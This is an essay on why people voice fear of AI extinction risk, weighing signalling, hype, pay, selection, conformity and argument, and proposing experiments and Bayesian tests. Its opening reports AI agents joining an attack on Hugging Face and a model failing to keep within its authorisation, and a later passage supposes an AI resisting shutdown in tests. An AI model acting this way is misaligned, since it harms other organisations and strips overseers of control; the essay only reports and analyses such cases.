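In July 2026 nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (AFP, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). After incidents of its own, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

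A company that only pretended to fear its products would seem to have no reason to lose money over them. The shelved release is better evidence of real fear than the two-week pause, because customers who wanted the new model may go to a rival. The pause probably cost less, and it produced headlines about how powerful the models were, which is the kind of attention Ng describes.

But a company whose software has broken into another company's systems also has a more ordinary reason to pause. It can expect lawsuits and official inquiries, and its managers would want to prevent another break-in even if they thought talk of extinction was nonsense. Car makers recall cars with faulty brakes for similar reasons. The pauses therefore show that managers took a malfunction seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of what those managers expect to happen to humanity.

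The pauses count most against the regulatory version, because a company that stops alone burdens only itself. They count less against the publicity version, whose defenders can treat any pause as an advertisement. But if those defenders would also have treated a refusal to pause as proof of insincerity, no decision by the company could have counted against their view. They could avoid this problem by predicting that pauses will be short and public, and will end when a competitor catches up. Their view gained some support in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. However, an executive who feared AI might make the same choice if he thought that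 stopping would only put a more careless company ahead.

### Salaries and grants

People who study AI risk for a living have a career stake in it. Andreessen says they "are paid to be doomers" and that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering panic is probably a bootlegger. His examples are weak. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of its links to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

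A more detailed argument took place online beneath an essay in which founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, criticised the case for doom as unfalsifiable. One reader replied that the founders stood to make a fortune and accused them of motivated reasoning. Another made the same accusation against the other side, writing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction, pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and his colleague Nate Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low. Yudkowsky replied without disputing the figures.

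A person's salary matters less than how much her pay would change if she gave up the belief. Another participant pointed out that a safety researcher at OpenAI starts at between 310,000 and 460,000 dollars, and probably receives shares as well. Soares was once an engineer at Microsoft and Google, so changing his mind might even raise his pay. But a philosopher who also earned 235,000 at such an institute, and whose next-best job was a lectureship at 90,000, would lose 145,000 a year by deciding that AI was safe. If pay distorts people's reasoning, it should do so most among those with the worst alternatives, who are not necessarily the best paid.

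A founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire if the company succeeds, which gives him a larger but uncertain stake in dismissing the danger. One founder replied that he had argued against the case for doom hundreds of times from 2023 onwards, before he planned to start the company. Yudkowsky has a similar defence. In 2001 he told his institute's main funder, who had backed it to build AI as fast as possible, that controlling AI might be a problem. The institute paid him very little for years afterwards. Later somebody gave him cryptocurrency, which he understood to be partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

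These histories suggest that neither man formed his opinion because of money. Money may still help people keep an opinion, since they can deceive themselves about why they hold it. It also determines who can argue full time. Donors support people who already worry about AI and investors support people who already don't, so both sides can gain well-paid advocates without anyone changing their mind for money.

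Pay may explain why people choose to work on AI better than it explains which side they take. As someone remarked in the same argument, strong views on either side of the AI debate pay far better than strong views about malaria or factory farming. Robin Hanson made a related point about academics in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks academia mainly certifies who is impressive, so AI risk would suit academics if it gave them new theorems to prove, even useless ones. Signalling would then explain why someone studies the risk, but she could study it without believing it is large.

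### Who stays in the conversation

Specialists in AI risk may agree with each other because people who already held that view were more likely to become specialists, which would be a selection effect. In his 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson admitted that most people who write about AI risk disagree with him. But he suspected that his view was closer to that of people who had considered the subject and "found better things to do".

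Hanson told Hanania that the people who stay then tend to develop a detailed case with its own terminology and invite one another to meetings to discuss it. Outsiders, he said, ask only whether the basic idea is plausible, as most people do when they hear the claim that the American government plotted the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his account, the insiders are annoyed that nobody answers their detailed arguments. They would also rather reply to a famous person who dismissed them in a sentence than to an obscure one who read their work, because the famous person's attention is worth having and his ignorance confirms their belief that critics know nothing. Hanson is himself a critic who feels neglected, so he has his own reason to like this account.

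In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) quotes a model by Philip Trammell that makes the filter more precise. In the model, how strong an argument seems to a listener depends partly on its actual strength and partly on chance. People who find the first round of arguments weak leave, and the others stay for the next. Trammell is especially concerned about long arguments in which every step sounds reasonable.

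Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a ten-step argument, each step convinces 80 per cent of those who hear it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. About 134 people hear the tenth step, and 107 of them accept it, so four in five of those who have heard the whole argument believe it. If all 1,000 had listened to the end, the same 107 would have accepted every step, but they would be only about one in nine of the audience. The believers will also notice that most people who heard the step a doubter rejected thought it was sound, whichever step it was. They will feel very secure whether or not the conclusion is true.

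True conclusions go through the same filter. Most readers give up on a long mathematical proof, and those who finish it are usually right to accept it. Selection is therefore a reason to give less weight to agreement among specialists, but not to think that they are mistaken. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* notes that 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all respondents to the same survey. Faith probably led many of them into the field, but some may have become believers by studying it, and the percentages don't show how many.

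One reader of Noosphere89's post resisted the case for AI risk for a time because he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. Over four years he read the critics, including Hanson, and changed his mind partly because they seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence for an argument, but thought the filter on who replies was so strong that this evidence is very limited. If the ablest doubters left the debate early, the remaining replies may be poor even though good ones exist.

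Hanson also suggests that how people picture intelligence affects whether they get past the first steps of the argument. He told AI Impacts that some people picture real intelligence as the mathematician John von Neumann, and suppose that only a handful of things made him so much better than everyone else. They may then expect that whoever discovers those things will suddenly be able to build a vastly superior machine. Hanson himself thinks intelligence consists of a great many small tools, which people improve slowly. If he is right about the psychology, people who love mathematics will find the extinction argument more natural than other people do, even when they have no one to impress.

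Similar selection effects apply to people who are less worried about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has a reason not to take a job building AI, so we should expect many AI engineers to be calm about the danger, however large it is.

### Getting along with colleagues

People who join a group because they agree with its members may come to agree even more. A new member may adopt her colleagues' opinion because she trusts them, or because dissent is unpleasant. The Mechanize founder who defended himself against the charge of greed thinks that friends and colleagues influence views on AI far more than money does. He points to the many billionaires who support higher taxes. A billionaire's support for higher taxes hardly affects his own tax bill, so he loses little by believing what the people around him believe.

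a16z published a much harsher version in Andreessen's essay, which calls concern about AI risk a cult. He compares it with millenarian movements, whose members expect a disaster to transform the world and a devoted few to bring about the change or survive it. The comparison proves little, because most warnings about a great catastrophe resemble this in some way. A physicist who feared nuclear war in 1950 also predicted sudden destruction and demanded drastic action, and he was not in a cult.

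Hanson suggested a more useful check to AI Impacts, asking believers how many of the others agree with them for the same reason. He had once polled people on Twitter about why democracy is good, and their answers split fairly evenly among four reasons. If people who fear AI were similarly divided, they might share a conclusion because they belong to the same group, and each find a reason for it afterwards. But several good reasons can support one conclusion, just as doctors might disagree about which harm from smoking is worst and still be right that people should stop.

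A group can also look more united than it is. On forums where most regular writers fear AI, people who don't share the fear can stay out of discussions about it, and a visitor who counts opinions will miss them. Similarly, people who do fear extinction could stay quiet in a laboratory where senior staff laugh at the idea.

Conformity overlaps with signalling when people repeat their group's opinion to show that they belong. The two differ once everyone in the group holds that opinion, because it then no longer distinguishes one member from another. If everyone at a dinner puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, a guest who wants to fit in will also say 10 per cent. A guest who wants to show unusual commitment has to say 30, or announce that she has stopped saving for retirement. Conformity therefore predicts that opinions in a group will converge, while signalling predicts that some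 members will keep going further than the rest.

### Argument and evidence

The simplest explanation is that people considered the argument for extinction risk and found it convincing, or watched AI systems improve and became worried. This explanation doesn't require anyone to gain from the belief. If it is right, people should change their minds when they meet new arguments or results, even when they lose by doing so. Yoshua Bengio, who did not go to work for a large technology company, became one of the most prominent people warning of extinction in 2023, soon after chatbots improved sharply. But AI also became a fashionable subject that year, so the timing alone can't show whether the better chatbots or the fashion influenced him.

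In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments), put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds and found some questions that both sides thought relevant, but neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

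If arguments produce the belief, exchanging them should have narrowed the gap, but the result is better evidence about settled opinions than about how people first form them. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, and the superforecasters had already discussed the subject in an earlier tournament without being persuaded. The result also fits Trammell's filter, because the arguments had convinced some of the specialists years before and had failed to convince the sceptics.

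Persuasion is the only explanation under which a growing danger should make the belief more common. The others could work the same way even if there were no danger.

### Turning the stories round

Most of these stories also work in reverse. One can say that a safety researcher exaggerates the risk because her job depends on its being high, or that an AI developer plays it down because his profits depend on its being low. One can also tell the same stories about nuclear war or climate change. The critics are equally open to such explanations. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, which regulation would burden, and Ng says in The Batch that he strongly favours open source. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about the effects of policies instead.

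Nearly everybody who argues about AI in public has a motive, so pointing to one shows very little. Anyone who has done only that is open to the objection that the same explanation could be applied to the other side. The objection fails when an explanation predicts something that the reversed explanation does not. For example, tobacco companies profited from denying that cigarettes caused cancer, and doctors who warned about cigarettes had careers to consider too. But the companies' internal documents later showed that they had privately known much of what they denied in public, as the explanation based on their motives predicted.

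The hype account similarly predicts that executives who warn of extinction don't fear it in private. The little that is publicly known about their private views suggests otherwise. An employee of one leading AI company told a journalist that he had discussed the matter privately with nearly everyone relevant, and that the concern was usually genuine. His account is relevant because it draws on private conversations, but it is modest evidence because he may have wanted to protect his colleagues.

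Astronomers who track asteroids depend on public money, yet they say that a catastrophic impact this century is very unlikely. So a career stake doesn't always produce alarm, and anyone who thinks salaries explain alarm about AI has to say why AI is different. The reason may be that other astronomers can check an asteroid's orbit, while warnings and reassurances about AI are both hard to check.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. A student might join the field because the argument convinced her, stay because she likes her colleagues, and become more outspoken because audiences reward it. The table shows where the explanations differ.

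| Explanation | Who gains, and how | Who should express most concern | When the concern should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | The speaker, when others notice the belief | People whose audience admires what the belief shows about them | When the audience changes, or the belief becomes too common to distinguish anyone |
| Commercial hype | AI companies, through investment and publicity | Executives who need money or attention | When warnings start to frighten investors or customers |
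| Regulatory advantage | Established companies, through rules that burden rivals | Companies that can easily afford to comply | When the rules threaten their own business |
| Salaries and grants | People with a career stake in the risk | Those who would lose most income by changing their minds | When better-paid work becomes available elsewhere |
| Selection | Nobody needs to gain | People who have followed the arguments furthest | When different people join or leave, even if no individual changes her mind |
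| Conformity | Group members, through easier relations with one another | People whose friends and colleagues are worried | When they change groups, or the group changes its mind |
| Argument and evidence | Nobody needs to gain | People who have met the strongest arguments and evidence, whatever their interests | When new arguments or results appear |

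## How can a signalling account be tested against its rivals?

An engineer who warns that AI may kill everyone could be showing off, protecting her salary, agreeing with her colleagues or reporting what she has concluded. The warning sounds the same in each case. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change something that matters in only some of them, such as who hears the engineer or what she earns, and see whether her answer changes too. Social scientists already test political opinions this way, and most of their tests would also work for opinions about AI.

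### Changing who hears the answer

The simplest test compares public answers with anonymous ones. Suppose a researcher asks people how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. She randomly tells half of them that she will publish their answers beside their names, and the other half that nobody will be able to trace their answers. If the public answers average 12 per cent and the anonymous ones 7 per cent, publicity raised the average by 5 percentage points. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in what they have read and what they earn, so neither can explain the gap.

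If people express different levels of worry about AI extinction to different listeners, that would support signalling. It would also support conformity and commercial hype, since people who want to fit in or sell something adjust their words to their listeners too. If people worry because the argument convinced them, the worry they express should not depend on who is listening.

People could also understate their estimates in public. An engineer whose managers laugh at talk of extinction might say 2 per cent in public and 10 per cent anonymously. A study of only well-known worriers would miss her, so the sample should include people who have publicly dismissed the risk.

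A researcher can also test a signalling account by changing the audience. Winegard, in *Luxury beliefs are not like luxury goods*, proposes a "date test". A man who arrives for a blind date in a Porsche improves his chances with almost anyone, but if he calls for abolishing the police, the effect depends on his date's politics. Winegard concludes that such opinions show which political tribe a person belongs to rather than how rich he is.

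Researchers could play strangers a recording of an actor either warning that AI could cause human extinction or dismissing the risk, then ask them to rate how intelligent he seems. If listeners rate him as more intelligent when he gives the warning, whatever their own views on AI, that would suggest that expressing fear of AI works as a general signal of intelligence. If only listeners who are already worried about AI do so, the warning would seem to work more as a signal of group membership.

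People may also change what they say when they learn who will read it. Both signallers and conformists would express more fear if told that their readers mostly fear AI. A researcher can tell the two apart by revealing the readers' average estimate of the risk, because conformists would match it and signallers would go beyond it.

Testing the claim that people express worry about AI to seem intelligent requires an audience that values intelligence but has no known view of AI. Some participants could write about AI risk for a high-IQ society, and others for a gardening club. If those writing for the high-IQ society express more worry, they may expect it to appeal to people who value intelligence. But they may instead assume that clever people fear AI and want to agree with them, so the researcher should ask participants afterwards what they thought their readers believed.

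### Hiding the answer and paying for accuracy

People who don't trust a promise of anonymity may still answer for show. A list experiment addresses this by not asking anyone which statements they accept. The researcher gives half the sample four unrelated statements, such as "I have visited Africa", and asks only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four and a fifth, "I think AI will probably cause human extinction". If the first half report an average of 2.1 true statements and the second half 2.4, about 30 per cent of people accept the added statement.

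The researcher can then compare this figure with what people say openly. If 45 per cent agree when she asks them directly, around 15 per cent seem to profess a belief they don't hold. If only 20 per cent agree openly, some people are hiding their fear.

The method is imprecise because the four irrelevant statements add a lot of random variation. With 1,000 people in each half, and totals that typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. A list experiment of this size could therefore detect the 15-point gap but would probably miss one of 5 points. Anyone who accepts all five statements also reveals that she accepts the sensitive one, so the list should combine statements that almost nobody would accept together.

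Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to say what they expect, even when another answer would sound better. Nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly forecasting extinction, so the researcher has to use forecasts that she can check soon, such as whether an AI system will do a particular job within two years. She should choose questions on which people who are worried about extinction disagree with people who aren't. If the worried people give milder forecasts when they are paid for accuracy, they were probably exaggerating some of their alarm to make an impression. Bets give participants the same reason to say what they expect, but put their own money at stake.

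Paying people for honest forecasts can't show where a sincere belief came from. A person who worries because of an argument and a person who worries because her friends do would both report what they believe. The sum also has to matter to the person receiving it. Five dollars may make a student think again, but it is unlikely to make a professor contradict three books she has written about the danger.

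### Before and after a new job

Suppose people who work on AI safety put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent on average, and similar people in other jobs put it at 3 per cent. The job may have made them more worried, or they may have chosen it because they were already worried. A researcher who had surveyed the same people years earlier, before any of them worked in AI safety, could tell which. If the future safety researchers already said 20 per cent, the difference is a selection effect. If they said 3 per cent and their estimates rose to 20 after they started work, something about the job changed their minds.

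People who work on AI risk could give high estimates of extinction risk because of their career stake, their colleagues or what they have learned. People who leave the field help to separate these explanations. If a woman moves to a bank but keeps her old friends, and her estimate soon falls, her career stake was probably keeping it high. If it falls only when she moves to another city and sees new people, conformity is a better explanation. If it doesn't fall at all, she may have learned something that convinced her.

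Grants offer a cleaner comparison, because some applicants for money to study AI risk narrowly succeed and others narrowly fail. Both groups cared enough to apply, and luck probably decided many of the close cases. If the winners are much more worried than the others two years later, the grant or the work it paid for probably caused the difference. People can also adjust their opinions in the hope of winning a grant, so researchers should first interview them well before they apply.

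### Responding to new evidence

Many people began to worry about AI when GPT-4 appeared. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks this can make sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. But he points out that a person who reasons well should not be able to predict that the next model will make her more worried.

Under probability theory, a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, but is sure that the next AI model will raise her estimate to 20 per cent, already has reason to say 20. If she instead thinks the model is equally likely to raise her estimate to 15 per cent or to lower it, the lower estimate must be 5 per cent for the two to average 10.

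Before an AI model is released, a researcher could ask people which results would make them more worried about extinction and which would make them less worried. If their risk estimates then rose after every impressive model but stayed the same after every disappointing one, that would suggest something besides evidence was influencing them. The same would apply to a sceptic who dismissed every advance as a trick. The test couldn't show whether the other influence was their audience, their salary or stubbornness.

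People can also commit to a date for reconsidering their beliefs. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as when the essay appeared, though its author admits to not knowing how to define that precisely. One reader objected that most people who expect powerful AI fairly soon think it is most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not surprise them.

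One date can't test everybody, but someone who expects disaster in 2035 can say what she expects AI to be doing by 2030 and how far she will lower her estimate of the risk if it isn't. A sceptic can likewise name an AI achievement that would worry him. If either refuses, an observer has some reason to doubt that the view rests on evidence.

### Samahita's experiments on luxury beliefs

The writer Rob Henderson introduced the term "luxury beliefs" in 2019. In *Luxury Beliefs are Like Possessions*, he defines them as opinions that give the upper class status while often harming the lower classes, such as support for defunding the police. Margaret Samahita, an economist at University College Dublin, tested whether such opinions work as signals, and her method would suit opinions about AI.

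*Luxury beliefs* (Samahita, 2024) begins with a signalling game in which a speaker of high or low status, which the observer can't see, states either a mainstream opinion or a novel one. Unlike the mainstream opinion, the novel one burdens anyone who states it, and it burdens low-status speakers more because they find it harder to live by.

The observer then chooses how much status, *r*, to credit the speaker with. Crediting him with status raises her payoff by *br* if he has high status, but it takes attention, which lowers her payoff by *r*²/2. If she thinks he has high status with probability *p*, her expected payoff is *pbr* − *r*²/2, which is greatest when *r* = *pb*. So she credits a speaker with status in proportion to how likely she thinks he is to have it.

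If *q* is the probability of high status after a mainstream opinion, a speaker gains *b*(*p* − *q*) in image by stating the novel opinion. He states it if this gain is at least as large as his cost. As with the degree in Spence's model, a small gain attracts nobody, a larger gain attracts only those with the lower cost, and a very large gain attracts everybody. The model predicts that more people will state the novel opinion as the gain increases. This assumes that *p* is greater than *q*, meaning that observers associate the novel opinion with high status.

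Samahita tested the assumption first. In March 2024 she recruited 299 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with Democrats, Republicans and independents in roughly equal numbers. They rated their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements, on subjects such as open borders, drug laws and university admissions tests, came from articles that had called them luxury beliefs. Participants also guessed the education and income of another participant who agreed with a given statement or its opposite, and could win two dollars for a correct guess.

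The opinions were poor signs of status. Once she controlled for differences such as age and politics, Samahita found no clear relation between agreement and education. Richer people agreed less, with those who earned at least $125,000 a year scoring 0.43 points lower than those who earned under $25,000. When someone held a luxury belief, participants were 18 percentage points more likely to guess that the person was still at college, 17 points less likely to guess that they had a degree, and 18 points more likely to guess that they earned less than $50,000. In an unplanned analysis, more educated Democrats agreed more, but richer Democrats agreed less.

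In April 2024 she recruited 534 people for the second experiment and paired them up. She told one member of each pair that their partner would see their answers, and the other that theirs would stay private. If people use these opinions to gain status, those with an audience should have agreed more, but with all her statistical controls they scored 0.03 points lower on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error from about 0.16 lower to 0.09 higher. The effect of an audience was not clearly larger for people who cared more about others' opinions, or for statements that more educated people had favoured in the first experiment.

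This is good evidence against a large average effect in that setting, but the setting gave people little reason to signal. The audience was a single stranger who would later look up a row of numbers in a spreadsheet. Samahita acknowledges that the pairs were close to anonymous, and that people are more likely to signal face to face, among others who admire the opinions. Her first experiment also makes the second less informative. Under her model, nobody states an opinion to gain status if it brings none, so the result can't show what people would do with an opinion that did bring status.

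Before testing whether people express concern about AI extinction to impress others, a study would need to find an audience that admires such concern. Attendees at an AI safety conference might qualify, and they could meet participants in person. Investors who admire bold optimism would be a useful comparison, because some people may exaggerate their confidence to please them.

### What does an opinion cost?

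Winegard thinks the comparison between beliefs and luxury goods fails because a poor man can't buy a Porsche to impress his date, but he can support open borders for free. According to Winegard, Henderson replies that the harm comes if governments act on the opinion. For example, fewer police would hurt people in poor neighbourhoods more than people with private guards.

Winegard replies that the poor man faces that danger whether he speaks or not. Suppose defunding the police would cost him 1,000 dollars, and his own support makes it more likely by one in a million. Speaking then costs him a tenth of a cent on average. If it might win him a second date, he should speak, and so should everybody else. Listeners would then learn nothing about anyone's wealth. The objection also applies to Samahita's game, which assumes that the novel opinion does more harm to people of low status. It doesn't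 apply to one harm she mentions, the discomfort of professing something you know would hurt you, but a man who wants to impress his date can probably put up with that.

The objection is at least as strong for AI. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so warning of it doesn't show that the speaker is protected from the consequences of being wrong. A pause in AI development, which some people worried about extinction want, would probably hurt well-paid engineers and shareholders before it hurt cleaners, nearly the reverse of Henderson's pattern.

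Noahpinion's *Are "luxury beliefs" a real thing?* points out that believing in Marxism-Leninism takes no time or effort, but spending hours a day defending Stalin on social media does. That wouldn't make the opinion a good sign of high pay, because an hour online costs a lawyer more in lost income than it costs a student. The people who spend the most time on it are likely to be those with little else to do.

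People who voice fear of AI may also face disapproval. *When Moral Expression Becomes the New Luxury Signal* (de Groot, 2026) summarises a research review suggesting that taking a moral stance can raise a person's status, depending on how much they seem to lose socially by taking it and whether it seems authentic. If so, fear of AI should impress people most in places where it is unpopular. A researcher could test this by telling some listeners that a speaker's colleagues agreed with his warning and others that they mocked him for it, then asking both groups to rate the same warning.

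Winegard's own explanation is tribal. He cites research by Zach Goldberg of the Manhattan Institute, which suggests that ideology predicts support for defunding the police better than income or education does. He also observes that Porsche owners don't campaign for everyone to have a Porsche, whereas people who want to abolish the police work hard to convert others. People who fear AI also try to convert others, which counts against the idea that they enjoy holding a rare opinion. But a tribe that wants more members would do this, and so would people who are frightened.

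Part of this dispute could be settled by testing Henderson's claim that people are reluctant to give up a luxury belief, as they are with possessions, but eager to discard it once it loses its social value. If fear of AI is such a belief, its early holders should lose interest as it becomes common, even without evidence that the danger is smaller. If they keep the belief and welcome the newcomers, Winegard's explanation or simple sincerity is more likely.

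### When signallers believe themselves

A belief could be both genuine and driven by a signalling motive, though Samahita treats these as alternatives in concluding that people's agreement with luxury beliefs "appears to be genuine rather than driven by a signaling motive". Hanson and Funkhouser argue that people come to sincerely believe what it benefits them to say. Someone who began to fear AI because her friends admired that fear may now be sincerely worried, and she will then give the same answer in public, in private and in a list experiment.

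This is the most serious difficulty for any test of signalling. The table compares her with someone who knows she is performing and with someone convinced by the argument.

| Change | Knows she is performing | Believes her own signal | Convinced by the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer becomes anonymous | Less concern | No change | No change |
| A researcher pays for accurate forecasts | Milder forecasts | Little change | No change |
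| New friends look down on the belief | Less concern at once | Concern fades slowly, in private too | No change unless they have good arguments |
| Strong evidence shows that the danger is small | No change while the audience still admires the belief | She finds reasons to reject it | Less concern |

The last two rows still distinguish someone who believes her own signal from someone who was convinced, but checking them takes time. A researcher could follow students whom a university randomly assigns to shared rooms. If those who live with admirers of the belief become more worried, and remain so in anonymous answers, social reward may have shaped what they think. Roommates also pass on arguments, so the researcher would have to ask what they had discussed. It would help if some students later moved away, because a belief that depended on admiration should weaken without it, while one that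 depended on an argument should last until the student hears a better one.

A researcher could also show people two studies of AI risk that are equally good, one alarming and one reassuring, and ask them to find flaws. People with a social reason to stay worried should be harder on the reassuring study. But so should anyone who is already worried, because people examine unwelcome results more closely. The researcher should therefore compare people who start with the same estimate of the risk but whose friends differ in how worried they are.

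The prediction about listeners is the best one to test, because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker deceives herself. If listeners consistently fail to think better of people who fear AI, the belief can't earn her admiration, and she couldn't have learned to adopt it from their reactions. Samahita's first experiment is therefore a better model for research on AI than the second.

If a study finds that expressing the belief doesn't impress listeners, a defender of the signalling account can say that the researcher chose the wrong listeners. That may be true, since an opinion can impress a few hundred people in San Francisco and nobody else. But if the researcher finds those people and they aren't impressed either, the defender might say that the believer is signalling to an imagined audience or to herself. If her anonymous answers match her public ones, the defender can call it self-deception,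 and if she changes her mind after new evidence, the defender can say she wants to look open-minded. Each reply could be right in a particular case, but together they allow for every possible result, so the account no longer predicts anything.

To keep a signalling account testable, its defender has to name the audience, the trait it is supposed to infer and roughly how long the belief should last once the admiration stops, all before seeing the results. An imagined audience doesn't count, because a signal needs a receiver who responds to it. The same rules apply to the claim that sceptics dismiss the danger to look sensible.

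### What is a warning worth as evidence?

Finding a signalling motive changes how much weight a listener should give a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk from AI is high. A sincere expert would express concern with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. A pure signaller would express concern with probability 0.7 in either case.

The probability that the risk is high and the sincere expert expresses concern is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the risk is low and the expert still expresses concern is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the expert expresses concern, the chance that the risk is high is therefore 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

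| Speaker | Chance of a warning if risk is high | Chance of a warning if risk is low | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.75 | 0.45 | 16% | 5% |
| Known signaller | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10% | 10% |

When the speaker is equally likely to be either type, the answer is below the midpoint between 10 and 31 per cent because signallers give warnings more often. On these figures, sincere experts warn 26 per cent of the time and signallers 70 per cent, so a warning raises the chance that the speaker is a signaller from 50 per cent to about 73.

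A listener who learns that the supposed expert was a pure signaller should lower their estimate from 31 per cent back to 10 per cent. Going lower, or concluding that the risk must be small because a vain man warned of it, would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The man's motive removes the evidence that his warning seemed to provide, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

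A speaker's motive counts against a claim only if it makes them more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. For example, an executive might talk freely about imaginary dangers because they attract investors, but keep quiet about real ones on his lawyers' advice. If he warns with probability 0.5 when the risk is high and 0.7 when it is low, his warning should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. To apply this argument to actual executives, a critic would need evidence that they behave this way, not just that they profit from AI.

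An expert's silence can also be evidence. If every warning at a meeting came from signallers and a sincere expert who was present said nothing, the listener should lower her estimate below 10 per cent. But her reason would be the expert's silence, and she would lose that reason if she learned that his employer had forbidden him to speak.

In philosophy, a debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to show that the belief lacks support. It works if the cause of the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and the believer has no other grounds for it. A woman who discovers that she fears AI only because her friends admire the fear should stop treating her conviction as evidence. But if she can also give an argument for the danger, a listener can judge that argument without knowing anything about her friends. The same applies to a man who dismisses the danger because doing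 so makes him feel sensible.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Robin Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that we ask how often experts see "radical potential" in their own field and invite others to fund it, and how often they turn out to be right. The answers would help us judge how far to trust insiders in general. Nobody could check such a track record for extinction itself, so a researcher would have to use warnings of smaller disasters.

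### Ten experts or one?

Many warnings should count for more than one, but only if they come from separate evidence. The odds that the risk is high start at 1 to 9. A warning from one sincere expert multiplies these odds by four, because such an expert is four times as likely to give it if the risk is high as if it is low. Warnings from two sincere experts who studied the matter independently raise the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent. Three such warnings raise the probability to 88 per cent, and ten leave almost no doubt.

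If the other nine only repeat what the first one wrote, the estimate should stay at 31 per cent. Real experts are usually somewhere between copying and independence, since they read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and even a small suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that all ten are repeating a single source or that they are independent. If all ten give a warning, her estimate should rise only to about 34 per cent. Ten independent experts would rarely all agree, so their agreement makes it more likely that they are copying.

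All ten may sincerely believe what they say, just as ten newspapers may honestly print the same mistaken report from one news agency. Ten experts who dismiss the danger because they have all read the same reassuring article provide no better evidence.

Hanson complained to AI Impacts that warnings are harder to communicate carefully when a subject has 100,000 fans as well as 100 experts. The fans also make it hard to count independent warnings, since most of them learned about the danger from the experts. To count them, a listener should ask each person what they have found out for themselves. If an engineer watched an AI system resist being switched off in her own tests, her warning adds new evidence, but a colleague who has read her report adds very little more unless he has repeated the tests or found a mistake in them.

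## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments of experts show?

Most AI researchers have never signed an open letter or told a journalist what they think about extinction, but surveys reach some of them. If AI researchers profess fear mostly for show, they should report little of it in survey answers that no colleague will read.

### A median of 5 per cent

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

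*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, the largest of the four. The team wrote individually to around 20,000 people and offered most of them about 50 dollars to take part, and 15 per cent did. One version of a question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

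The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. For example, ten answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 68 per cent would have this median and mean. The question also covers futures in which people survive but never regain control, so the median for extinction alone might be lower.

AI Impacts knew whom it had contacted and paid, so respondents were not strictly anonymous, but it does not publish names beside answers. Respondents therefore could not have impressed their colleagues by answering 20 per cent instead of 2. Half of them still put the probability at 5 per cent or more. This is fairly strong evidence against the crudest version of the charge, in which AI researchers privately think the danger is imaginary and talk about it to look clever. It is not evidence against the subtler version, in which people come to believe the claims they make as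 signals.

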